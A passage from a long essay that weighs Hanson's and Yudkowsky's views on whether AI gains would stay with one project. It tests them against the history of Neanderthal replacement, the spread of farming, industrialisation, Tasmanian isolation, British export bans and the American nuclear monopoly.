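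Hanson's argument is strongest when many independent groups do the research, and it weakens as the research becomes concentrated in a few companies. If one of a hundred equal projects keeps its improvements secret, it gets a hundred improvements a month and each of the others gets 99. With three projects, the secretive one gets three and the others get two each, so it improves one and a half times as fast.

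Open-source chess programs had helped move Yudkowsky towards Hanson's view, and their later history gave each man some support. In December 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and within hours became stronger than Stockfish, the leading open-source program. One company with a new method and a lot of computing power had overtaken years of shared work. But AlphaZero's large lead lasted only a year or two. DeepMind described the method publicly, and volunteers used it to build Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer championship in 2019. Stockfish added its own neural network in 2020.

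### Later versions of the argument

Hanson restated his case in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book mostly about a society of emulated people, and Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson wrote that a small team's AI would have to become better at innovating or stealing than the rest of the world combined, even though the rest of the world would also be innovating and guarding against theft. He said this reminded him of a comic-book super-villain plot, and he gave fifteen reasons to doubt it, among them that a few geniuses don't produce most research progress and that research today isn't vastly underfunded. A reader complained that Hanson's sources didn't support him as strongly as his wording suggested, and Muehlhauser agreed.

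Another reader, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, described a feedback loop that could affect the whole industry. He had predicted about a decade earlier that once AI visibly worked, the field would attract a great deal of money and talent, and the better results would attract still more. He compared this to aviation, which had almost no funding before 1910 but had scheduled international flights by the end of the 1920s. In Hall's account, a leader's success helps its rivals raise money even if they learn none of its methods.

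In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson argued that three things are each quite rare: very sudden advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that stay secret within one project for long. If each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, all three would occur together once in a thousand cases. But a reader pointed out that an AI able to improve itself might produce an advance that was both sudden and broad. If broad improvements always came suddenly, the chance of all three would be one in a hundred. Hanson also expected AI to progress far more slowly than it has. In the 2019 interview, he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

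Drexler questioned whether an intelligence explosion would involve a single AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described advanced AI as a collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translating a document or designing a circuit. AI research is itself a series of jobs, including writing code, preparing data and testing models. Developers could automate these one by one, and progress might become extremely fast without any AI rewriting itself. Many firms could take part, each offering some services and buying others. But one company could also own all the services needed for AI research and keep them for its own use, so Drexler's argument is stronger against a single all-powerful AI than against a single dominant project.

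The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both a fast intelligence explosion and a local one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, much as electricity did. After a method is invented, firms still have to build useful products and customers have to reorganise their work around them. In areas such as medicine, safety requirements slow this further. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments could restrict powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread.

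Hanson thinks the world economy might one day double every month, so he agrees on little with people who expect AI to be adopted slowly, except that one project is unlikely to take over. Slow adoption would give followers more time to catch up with a leader. But a company that could use AI to do its own research wouldn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt it.

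## Who gained from the arrival of humans, farming and industry

Hanson's argument that AI gains would spread relies partly on a historical trend in which the leaders of each growth transition gained less than the leaders of the one before. According to his *History of Transition Inequality* (2008), at most a few thousand early humans gave rise to everyone alive today. Invading farmers supplied between 20% and 50% of the later population in the places he looked at. Western Europeans, who started the industrial revolution, increased their relative number of descendants by less than a factor of 2.5.

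In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked why these transitions had happened and whether the same causes were still operating. A simpler question is whether the figures are right. Since 2008, geneticists have recovered DNA from thousands of ancient people, and this evidence changes the account of both the human and farming transitions.

### Humans, Neanderthals and Denisovans

Hanson dates the arrival of humans to about two million years ago. In IEEE Spectrum, he described growth from about 10,000 protohumans to an eventual 4 million or so, which is between eight and nine doublings. He didn't know how many individuals first had the crucial brain change. His figure of a few thousand founders comes from later bottlenecks, when the population that gave rise to everyone now alive was very small.

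Genetic evidence supports a small number of founders, at least for part of humanity. The geneticist Razib Khan writes in his newsletter that people outside Africa descend mainly from a few thousand individuals who lived between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago. But this doesn't show that the founders had a large advantage, because a drought can shrink a population, and a group can stay small for a long time before it spreads. What happened to a group's competitors is better evidence of how much the group gained by being ahead.

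When modern humans spread out of Africa, they moved into the territory of at least two other human groups, Neanderthals in Europe and western Asia and Denisovans further east. The Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Modern humans had interbred with both groups, though geneticists didn't yet know this in 2008. People outside Africa carry about 1% to 4% Neanderthal DNA, according to *Faster inference of complex demographic models from large allele frequency spectra* (2026), and Khan puts the Denisovan share at nearly 5% in New Guinea and among some indigenous groups in the Philippines.

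The Neanderthal share was already low a few thousand years after the groups mixed. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (2024) reports 2.9% in people who lived in what are now Germany and the Czech Republic about 45,000 years ago. Khan warns that these percentages are a poor guide to how many people originally mixed, because natural selection makes some genes more common and others rarer. Still, a person with 2% Neanderthal ancestry inherited 49 times as much from the later arrivals, so Hanson was right that they almost completely displaced the earlier ones.

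This case is awkward for both men. Yudkowsky argued that humans left chimpanzees behind because genes couldn't cross between them. But modern humans largely replaced Neanderthals even though the two groups could exchange genes.

One possible reason is that very little passed from modern humans to Neanderthals, the direction that would have helped the Neanderthals. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (2026) describes a search for recent modern human ancestry in ten Neanderthals who lived between about 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. When two groups mix, their children inherit long unbroken stretches of DNA from each side, and these stretches get shorter with every generation. If these Neanderthals' ancestors had mixed with modern humans within the previous 500 generations, the ten should have had several stretches of modern human DNA longer than one centimorgan, a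 unit of distance along a chromosome. The longest candidate was 0.41 centimorgans. Yet modern humans were already in Europe, and one of the ten came from a layer of sediment that also held a bone researchers attribute to a modern human.

Evidence from ten individuals in one part of Europe can't rule out mixing elsewhere, and the children of mixed couples may have grown up among modern humans. Genes had also passed into Neanderthals much earlier. *Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on Neanderthal origins, cites estimates that Neanderthals got about 5% of their ancestry from the modern human line between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* (2026) also reports mixing about 200,000 years ago. So genes could pass in both directions, but small and occasional exchanges weren't enough to keep the two groups equal.

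Some of the genes that passed to modern humans were useful. Many Tibetans, for example, have a gene variant from Denisovans that helps them live at high altitude. Such sharing helps the recipients, and here they were already the more successful group.

Replacement can also limit sharing. The economist Angus Chu, who has modelled interbreeding between Neanderthals and modern humans, attributes the low share of Neanderthal DNA in living people to the Neanderthals' relatively early extinction. If that is right, a faster replacement leaves less time for anything to pass between the two groups.

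The Neanderthals are a less direct test of Hanson's trend than they seem, because they descended from the first movers in his human transition, as modern humans and Denisovans did. *Hypothesis* puts the split between the modern human line and the ancestors of Neanderthals and Denisovans at roughly 700,000 to 800,000 years ago, over a million years after that transition began. The Neanderthals' disappearance 40,000 years ago shows that one group could still replace another long after both had the benefits of a transition.

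### Farmers and foragers

Farming could spread because farmers moved into new land or because the people already there copied them. Hanson based his range of 20% to 50% on Europe, Africa and Bali. In his 2011 debate with Yudkowsky, he said the split was more like fifty-fifty between farmers who took over territory and locals who copied and interbred with them. Most of these estimates came from the DNA of living people. Ancient DNA shows that the outcome varied much more from place to place.

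In much of Europe, incoming farmers replaced nearly all the foragers at first. These farmers came originally from Anatolia, in modern Turkey, and reached central Europe about 7,500 years ago. People in the earliest farming villages there usually got less than a tenth of their ancestry from local foragers. Selina Brace and colleagues found in 2019 that the farmers who reached Britain about 6,000 years ago mixed very little with the people already living there. Morten Allentoft and colleagues reported in 2024 that farmers in Denmark replaced the foragers there within a few generations.

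Hanson's range is nevertheless close to the truth for many Europeans alive today. The first farmers supply roughly a third to a half of the ancestry of people in much of northern Europe, and more in the south. The rest comes mainly from herders who began to spread across the continent from the grasslands north of the Black Sea about 5,000 years ago, rather than from surviving foragers. In Britain, people who carried the herders' ancestry replaced about 90% of the gene pool within a few centuries. The herders' ancestors had acquired domestic animals from neighbouring peoples, so in Britain the descendants of late adopters displaced the descendants of some of the earliest farmers.

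Elsewhere, foragers became farmers themselves. Iosif Lazaridis and colleagues found in 2016 that the early farmers of the Levant and those of western Iran descended from different local foragers. In western Anatolia, Dilek Koptekin and colleagues found in 2025 that people's ancestry had stayed much the same for thousands of years while their way of life changed. Mark Lipson and colleagues reported in 2025 that people in eastern Algeria and Tunisia were still mostly descended from local foragers after farming and herding reached the region. European farmers contributed about a fifth of one person's ancestry there and less of the others'.

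The wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse were in between. In work first released in 2025, Iñigo Olalde and colleagues found that people there still had about half their ancestry from foragers some 3,000 years after such high levels had disappeared from most of Europe. Much of the farmer ancestry came from women who had joined local communities.

Outcomes varied just as much in Africa. Farmers who spoke Bantu languages spread from west-central Africa across much of the continent over the past few thousand years. People in Malawi today have almost no ancestry from the foragers who once lived there, while some Bantu-speaking groups in southern Africa get a fifth or more of their ancestry from earlier inhabitants.

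Farmers often replaced neighbouring foragers, even though they couldn't keep their wheat fields secret. One reason is that farmers multiplied quickly. Suppose farmers make up one in fifty of a region's people and their numbers grow by 1% a year while there is spare land. If the number of foragers stays the same, after 500 years there will be about 145 times as many farmers, and they will outnumber the foragers by three to one. The foragers have those 500 years to copy them. Where crops grew badly or wild food was plentiful, as in the Rhine–Meuse wetlands, farmers probably multiplied more slowly and foragers had longer to adapt.

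These regional figures don't show how much any one group of first farmers gained worldwide. People took up farming independently in at least seven places, according to the economic historian Johan Fourie's *Why are the Danes so Individualistic?* (2026). Wheat farmers from the Middle East had little chance of taking over China, where people had already domesticated rice and millet. So the gains from farming were widespread partly because several groups discovered it separately, without needing to learn it from each other.

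Early farmers also gained very little in comfort. Fourie writes that they were substantially shorter than hunter-gatherers, which suggests that they lived worse. They did gain in numbers. Yudkowsky described some areas as going from well-nourished hunter-gatherers to a hundred times as many poorly nourished farmers.

### Western Europe and the rest of the world

By Hanson's figures, Western Europe's share of the world's population fell from about 18% in 1500 to about 4% when he wrote. Many descendants of Western Europeans live elsewhere, but he guessed that probably no more than half of people today descend from the Western Europeans of 1500. He concluded that they had gained less than a factor of 2.5.

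The arithmetic is slightly off, since 50 divided by 18 is about 2.8. That figure also leaves out the fall in everyone else's share, from 82% to 50%. If half the world now descends from the Western Europeans of 1500, their ratio to everyone else has gone from 18:82 to 1:1, an increase of about 4.6 times. The 18% starting point may also be wrong. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Western Europe had about 13% of the world's population in 1500 and 18% of its output. Starting from 13%, the ratio would rise about 6.7 times.

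But Hanson's figure of half the world is only an upper limit. Western Europeans' share of descendants is probably much lower if people count in proportion to their ancestry, so that somebody with one Western European grandparent counts as a quarter. Even if everyone now in Europe, the Americas and Oceania had entirely Western European ancestry, they would be only about 22% of the world's population. Ignoring the small amount of such ancestry elsewhere, the ratio would have risen by less than a third since 1500.

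But population is a poor measure of what they gained. In farming societies, better harvests mostly led to more people, and average incomes rose little. *Culture and the Great Escape* explains that a society could escape this pattern if higher wages no longer led to population growth, or if land became less important to production. Western Europe eventually managed both. As a result, much of its growth went into higher incomes. Hanson briefly acknowledged that its gains in GDP were larger.

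By Maddison's estimates, the average Western European's income was about 1.3 times the average Chinese person's in 1500, twice in 1820, six times in 1913 and ten times in 1950. Industry didn't cause all of this gap, since part of it opened long before there were factories and part came from decline in China. Tanner Greer's *Another look at the rise of the west but with better numbers* uses estimates by the economic historian Stephen Broadberry, in which the average Chinese person was twice as rich in 1000 as in 1850. By 1200, Western Europe was already richer than most other parts of the world.

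The products of industry spread faster than the ability to make them. Cambridge University Press' *Why Europe* (2026) gives the example of British spinning machines, which cut the price of cotton yarn by 93% between 1785 and 1825. Merchants could ship cheap yarn anywhere, but sustained growth took much longer to reach most of the world. Indian hand spinners faced British competition for decades before India had many mills of its own. China has since closed most of the income gap, and Western Europeans are now only two or three times as rich as Chinese people on average, but catching up took well over a century.

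The gap in political control was also very large. Europeans ruled about 35% of the world's land in 1800, counting former colonies such as the United States, and about 84% by 1914. The table compares these measures by how much the leaders' share rose relative to everyone else's.

| Measure | Earlier share | Later share | Increase relative to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descendants of Western Europeans, at Hanson's upper limit | 18% in 1500 | 50% today | 4.6 times |
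| Western European ancestry, on the generous assumption above | 18% in 1500 | 22% today | 1.3 times |
| World output of Western Europe and its main settler countries | 18% in 1500 | 54% in 1913 | 5.3 times |
| Land under Europeans or in their former colonies | 35% in 1800 | 84% in 1914 | 9.8 times |

The start date also matters, because a comparison that starts in 1500 counts the European conquest of the Americas as a gain from industry. Europeans conquered much of the Americas in the sixteenth century, with ships, guns and diseases that killed most of the inhabitants. The land figures start in 1800, which avoids this problem, though steamships and modern rifles weren't the only reasons Europeans ruled so much land by 1914.

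### Did Britain gain much over its neighbours?

Hanson treated Western Europe as a single unit because he thought Britain had gained little relative to its neighbours. In 2011 he made the same point about Edinburgh. He said the city had some advantage from being there at the start of the industrial revolution but didn't take over the world, because it and other parts of Northern Europe needed each other.

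Income figures mostly support him. By Maddison's estimates, the average person in Britain was about 60% richer than the average Western European in 1870, but only about 5% richer in 1973. Even the 1870 lead was modest compared with the gap between Europe and Asia.

Other measures are less favourable to his claim. The population of England and Wales rose from about 9 million in 1801 to over 32 million in 1901, while France's rose from about 29 million to about 40 million. Millions also left Britain for North America and Australia. So even in numbers of descendants, Hanson's preferred measure, Britain gained a lot relative to France. The United Kingdom had about 2.5% of the world's population in 1913, but its empire governed nearly a quarter of it, far more than any other European empire.

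Even so, Britain could never dictate to the rest of Europe. Germany had overtaken it in steel production by the 1890s and fought it to near exhaustion in the First World War. Interdependence and copying seem to have protected countries that industrialised soon after Britain from its power much more than they protected countries that industrialised late.

### Is there a trend?

Hanson's three figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. The few thousand early humans are a count of founders, the 20% to 50% for farming is a share of the later population, and the 2.5 for industry is the ratio of a later share to an earlier one. A group that starts with 18% of the world's people can multiply its share by at most 5.6, even if it replaces everyone else, while a group that starts with 0.1% can multiply its share by up to 1,000. Some of the apparent decline in first movers' gains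 may come from treating a region as large as Western Europe as the first mover.

The pattern could also be a coincidence, since the gains from three transitions would fall in descending order one time in six by chance. Hanson added an older example, the first multicellular organisms. He said their descendants soon dominated the metabolism of life on Earth. A reader replied that multicellular life dominates only the tiny fraction of living things that people find interesting.

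Another reader of the same post objected that the inequality that matters is in power. The motion debated in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* was also about control. By this measure, inequality rose rather than fell between farming and industry. No early farming society controlled more than a small part of the world, while the early industrial countries and their former colonies held most of its land. Better transport and communication help people share knowledge, but also help them conquer and govern distant places.

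Numbers of descendants could also have become more equal without any improvement in sharing, because fewer generations now fit into each doubling of the economy. According to *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), the farming population doubled every thousand years, or forty generations of 25 years each. A farming group that raised 10% more surviving children per generation than its neighbours would grow about 45 times as large relative to them over that period. The same advantage produces a difference of only about 6% in the fifteen years or so that the industrial economy takes to double.

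AI could reverse this effect if a generation is the time it takes to copy a program. But every copy needs a computer to run on, so a project could outnumber its rivals only as fast as it acquired more chips or reduced the computing power each copy needed. If a generation is the time it takes to train a better model, it currently lasts months, and only a few would fit into the time a very fast-growing economy takes to double.

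Hanson didn't claim to be very certain about any of this. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern of past growth didn't continue, Hanson gave that a 25 to 50 percent chance.

The history doesn't justify his stronger claim that first movers gain less each time, but it does support the narrower claim that no group as small as a single town or workshop took over the world through farming or industry. Everyone involved in both transitions, though, was human and could in principle learn what the leaders knew. Even then, the leaders included whole regions with many millions of people, and some of those who learned too late lost their land or independence.

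## How long secrecy and isolation have kept knowledge from spreading

If followers can learn what a leader knows, the leader's advantage lasts only as long as the learning takes. In the past, this has taken anywhere from a few years to thousands of years. Seas and long distances caused the longest delays, and most laws against sharing knowledge worked badly.

### Isolated islands

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia over a land bridge about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the sea rose and covered the bridge, leaving a strait about 200 kilometres wide. The anthropologist Henrich (2004) reports in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and fishing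 nets.

Isolation had kept out whatever the mainlanders invented in the meantime. Henrich also argued that the Tasmanians had lost skills they once had. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years. Fish bones disappear at about the same time, though some archaeologists think the bones came from the stomachs of seals and that the Tasmanians had never fished.

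Henrich's explanation was that a small population can't keep up difficult skills. In his model, everybody tries to copy the most skilled person they know. The typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α. But copies also vary, by an amount β, and a few people do better than their teacher through luck or experiment. With *N* learners, average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

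A larger group is more likely to include somebody who surpasses the teacher and becomes the next teacher. If α is eight times β, the skill improves with more than about 1,700 learners and declines with fewer. For an easier skill, with α six times β, about 230 learners are enough. A fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000 would make the harder skill decline while the easier one kept improving. Henrich estimated that roughly 800 Tasmanians were learning a typical adult skill.

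Henrich argued that the Tasmanians would have had a use for the missing tools. He compared the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in an even colder place and also ate seals, birds and shellfish. The Fuegians had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes, and making one of their arrows took fourteen steps and seven different tools. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had regular contact with larger groups to the north.

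Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this account. They accept only one loss as definite, that of bone points, which people made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept making baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which are all harder to make. They also note that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. Henrich had considered this and calculated that learning partly from parents slows the process but doesn't change how many learners a skill needs. His result holds only if people sometimes copy the most skilled people. If they copy only their parents, or whatever most people do, group size doesn't matter.

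Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for the same effect in ten Pacific island societies. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), they compared the tools that islanders used to get food from the sea around the time of early European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Contact with other islands also seemed to help. Yap, with fewer than 5,000 people but frequent contact, had 43 kinds, while Manus, with 13,000 people but little contact, had 28. But Hawaii was also very isolated, so a large population can apparently maintain many kinds of tool without much outside contact.

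Ten islands are a small sample, and other tests have given different results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation. Two, including Kline and Boyd's, supported population size and six didn't. In four of those six, only the risk of running short of food was associated with more complex tools. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023) mentions that the effect of population size may be more reliable among people who farm or herd. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), which covers 40 such groups, population size accounts for about 27% of the variation in how many kinds of food-getting tool a group had and 39% in how many parts the tools had.

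Isolation clearly kept mainland inventions out of Tasmania for thousands of years, but it is doubtful whether it also made the Tasmanians forget what they knew. Henrich's model depends on people copying imperfectly. A small AI project can copy its own software exactly, so it wouldn't lose skills this way.

### When some isolation helps

A barrier between groups can also increase what they achieve together. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked groups of six people to develop a virtual medicine by combining three ingredients at a time. Some combinations unlocked a new ingredient, which led to more new ingredients along one of two routes. The best medicines needed the third new ingredient from each route.

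Each person had 72 attempts. In the fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each attempt. The partly connected groups worked in three separate pairs, and from the halfway point people occasionally visited another pair. Seven of the twelve partly connected groups reached the third ingredient on both routes, but none of the fully connected groups did. The fully connected groups were ahead early, but their members all copied the best recipe so far and stopped exploring the other route. On average, these groups found their best medicine after only 35 attempts.

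Some partly connected groups failed, three of them because all their pairs had happened to take the same route and so had nothing to combine. Copying was effortless in this experiment, but Derex and Boyd expect that small groups outside the laboratory would lose some skills, and that a moderate amount of contact would be best. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) describes another experiment, in which people made paper planes. Planes flew further over successive generations when each person could learn from one earlier maker, but not when they could learn from two or four, possibly because people couldn't remember so many designs.

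The partly separated groups did well because they eventually shared what they had found. If AI projects kept their methods secret for a year and then published them, they might together make more progress than projects that shared everything daily. Such secrecy could speed up the whole field without giving any one project a lasting lead.

### Britain's export bans

Governments have often tried to stop knowledge from spreading. According to Kelly and O'Rourke's *Industrial policy on the frontier* (2023), Venetian glassblowers in the late Middle Ages faced the death penalty if they tried to practise their craft abroad. Britain had laws against exporting technology or skills for almost 150 years. In 1696 Parliament banned the export of stocking frames, knitting machines with more than 2,000 parts. In 1719, after France had tried to recruit British craftsmen, it banned skilled workers from emigrating.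 It extended the export ban to tools for making cotton and linen in 1750, to all textile machinery, including models and plans, in 1781, and to metalworking technology in 1785.

Exporters and craftsmen often evaded the bans. Exporters hid machine parts in other cargo or bribed customs officers, and a craftsman who left his tools behind looked like any other traveller. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post on the historian David Jeremy's research, describes smugglers loading heavy machinery at major ports and buying insurance in case officials found it. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) calls the officials very ingenious but concludes that the policy became harder and harder to enforce. He quotes a letter from Samuel Mearbeck, who had arrived in Boston with his cutlery tools. When customs officers there asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath,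 Mearbeck answered with a line from a satirical poem that blames a false oath on whoever demands it. Parliament let craftsmen emigrate freely from 1824 and lifted the last restrictions on machinery in 1843.

Even so, other countries took years to adopt British methods. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning machine in 1769, but nobody ran one successfully in the United States until Samuel Slater did in 1790. Slater had served an apprenticeship in an English mill and emigrated in defiance of the ban. His backer in Rhode Island, Moses Brown, had already bought American copies of the machines but couldn't get them to work properly. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* explains that buyers of machines or designs often still needed experienced workers to come with them. France had understood this early, and for decades it paid John Holker,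 an exile from near Manchester, to entice English workmen to France.

The law does not explain all of the 21 years. Jeremy found in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* that markets and technical difficulties also affected when businesses around Philadelphia took up the new machines. Secrets can also last without a law to protect them. Europeans bought large quantities of Chinese porcelain from the sixteenth century onwards and could examine it closely, but nobody in Europe made true porcelain until 1708.

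### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States protected its atomic research much more carefully than Britain had protected its spinning machines. It was the only country with atomic bombs for a little over four years, from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

Most of the Americans in charge had expected the Soviet Union to take longer to build a bomb. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects their forecasts. In November 1945, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, told the Senate that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy. Several physicists said five or six years. An October 1946 intelligence estimate, reproduced in a CIA history, put the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. People with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. Groves, for instance,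 knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. He was right that uranium and heavy industry would hold the Soviet Union back more than physics would. But he didn't foresee how much Stalin would make a ruined country sacrifice for the bomb, or that people would find uranium to be fairly common once they searched for it.

Soviet spies reported on the bomb years before anyone had built one. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb project, says a British report reached Moscow in October 1941. It concluded that a bomb was feasible and would need about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. The Soviet government did nothing at first. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. According to The Independent, he told an intelligence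 adviser, "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar."

Stalin approved a small atomic bomb project in 1942. In May 1945 its leaders were asking for only 400 more staff for their main laboratory. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, mostly as miners and builders. Soviet spies had delivered excellent information for almost four years, but only a public demonstration of the bomb persuaded the government to spend on that scale.

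Spies' information saved the Soviet bomb programme time once it was under way. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that the physicist Klaus Fuchs alone had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years (Papers Past, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*). The timing of the Soviet tests fits his estimate. The first bomb closely followed the American design used on Nagasaki, and the Soviet Union tested an improved design of its own two years later, in September 1951, though that test might have come sooner if the scientists hadn't spent time on the copy. Holloway believes Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without spies, though more slowly, since two of them had calculated by 1941 that about ten kilograms of uranium would be enough. Without espionage, the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four.

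Materials mattered about as much. In 1945 a Soviet team found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Igor Kurchatov, scientific director of the Soviet atomic project, estimated that the find saved a year in building its first experimental reactor.

On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the United States itself published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project. The Atomic Heritage Foundation notes that the report described the secret production sites and the basic physics of the bomb. A rival could learn from it which approaches were worth funding.

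### Technologies that nobody hid

People can know all about a technology and still not use it. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that buying a spinning jenny, an early hand-powered machine, would have returned 38% a year in England in the 1770s and 2.5% in France, and would have lost money in India. Wages were lower in France and India, so saving labour saved less money. Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*, cautions that the jenny would have been profitable even at French wages if it had cost as little in France as in England. Whether the obstacle was low wages or the machine's higher price, French spinners had a reason not to buy it that was unrelated to secrecy.

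Britain also kept its lead in cotton long after other countries had learned to spin by machine. Lancashire had about 46% of the world's spindles in both 1850 and 1903, although its wages were six times those in Japan and nine times those in China. Crafts attributes this to having so many suppliers, skilled workers and merchants in one place. Foreign competitors could buy the machines but couldn't easily reproduce that concentration.

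A follower with the right resources can overtake the leader. British and French firms made the early breakthroughs in synthetic dyes. German firms copied them in the 1860s, when Germany had no national patent law to stop them. As Kelly and O'Rourke recount, Germany had plenty of trained chemists, and by 1914 its firms and their foreign subsidiaries made about 90% of the world's dyes.

In 2010, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn published estimates of when 15 technologies had reached each of 166 countries over the previous two centuries. On average, a technology arrived 45 years after its invention. The delay was over a century for steam and motor ships, but less than twenty years for personal computers.

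Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries now get new technologies almost as soon as rich ones, but that the gap in how much they use them has widened. Two countries might install their first telephones in the same decade, for example, but one might end up with ten times as many per person. In Comin and Mestieri's model, these changes in arrival and use account for about 80% of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820. Poverty also stops people from buying machines, so the income gap probably causes some of the gap in use.

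### Did better sharing speed up growth?

Hanson's theory that better sharing caused the growth transitions relies on long-distance trade in seeds and animals to explain the transition to farming. In *A History Of Foom*, he argued that farming made this trade easier because farmers stay in one place, where traders can find them.

The dates don't fit this very well. Derex and Boyd mention that people were already moving tools and raw materials long distances in the Upper Palaeolithic, tens of thousands of years before farming. But wheat didn't reach China until more than 5,000 years after people in the Middle East domesticated it. In much of Europe, farmers brought their seeds with them and replaced the people already there, so seeds didn't spread there mainly through trade. Seeds can also be hard to move. People in southern Mexico domesticated maize about 9,000 years ago, but it became a staple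 in eastern North America only about a thousand years ago, partly because farmers had to breed plants that could ripen in a shorter summer.

Moving crops could still have a very large effect. The economists Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian estimated in 2011 that the potato, which Europeans brought from South America, accounted for about a quarter of the Old World's population growth between 1700 and 1900. This shows that sharing a crop can speed up growth among people who already farm, a weaker claim than Hanson's.

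Hanson attributed industrialisation to networks of specialists, such as farmers who met and wrote for journals. But English farming was already productive before most of these networks existed. By Crafts's figures, not much more than a third of Britain's workers were in agriculture by the mid-eighteenth century, while Arthur Young's *Annals of Agriculture*, one of the best-known farming journals, started in 1784. The economic historian Joel Mokyr similarly argues that Britain industrialised because people made useful knowledge easier to find. Crafts finds this theory attractive but says nobody has measured the effect, and practical know-how may have spread more through factories and towns than through manuals and scientific societies.

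British inventors found it hard to stop each other from copying. Patent holders won only a third of patent cases between 1750 and 1829, according to Kelly and O'Rourke, and Arkwright lost his patents on his spinning and carding machines. This supports Hanson, since the cotton industry grew extremely fast while its main inventions were open to almost any British manufacturer. But easier sharing doesn't always bring faster growth. Printing made knowledge much easier to share from the 1450s, yet Europe's economic growth didn't speed up for another three centuries. Sharing probably helped both transitions, but this evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause, so it is also weak support for expecting that whatever speeds up growth next will spread the gains widely.

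### Three things a barrier can block

To match a leader, a follower has to know that something is possible, know how to do it and have the means. The sea around Tasmania blocked all three, because nobody there could have heard of the mainland's boomerangs. A leader can seldom keep secret for long that something is possible, since using or selling the result usually reveals it. That news can still matter a great deal, as the Soviet reaction to Hiroshima shows.

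Know-how takes longer to spread, especially when it depends on experience that is hard to write down. The delay can be considerably shorter when a few of the right people move, as Slater and Fuchs did. Lacking the necessary materials or equipment can hold a follower back indefinitely. Eighty years after the Smyth Report, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Many of the others have chosen not to build them, but enriched uranium and plutonium are also still difficult to make, and governments watch them closely. Someone who stole a trained AI model would get much of the know-how at once, but would still need the chips to run it.

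## Why humans outstripped chimpanzees

The sea cut Tasmanians off from people they could have learned from, but humans and chimpanzees have lived near each other in parts of Africa for as long as both species have existed. Chimpanzees have still picked up almost nothing of what people know, and they can't inherit human genes either. So neither humans' larger brains nor their growing store of knowledge spread to chimpanzees, and researchers disagree about which of these advantages matters more.

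### A slow start

Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, date the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* gives a date of about 7 million years ago. For roughly the first half of the time since the split, human ancestors walked upright but had brains not much bigger than a chimpanzee's. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old. Brains began to grow quickly around two million years ago and were near their present size by 300,000 years ago. Stone tools changed much less, and people made hand axes to a similar design for more than a million years.

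Human ancestors also seem to have been few for most of this time. The evidence is indirect and comes from their descendants' genes. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* notes that humans are less genetically diverse than any other great ape. Geneticists often express diversity as an effective population size, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of variation. Yoo and colleagues estimate this at about 198,000 for the common ancestors of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos, while the usual figure for humans is around 10,000. A short population crash can also produce a low figure, so it isn't a head count, but it fits a species that was rarely numerous.

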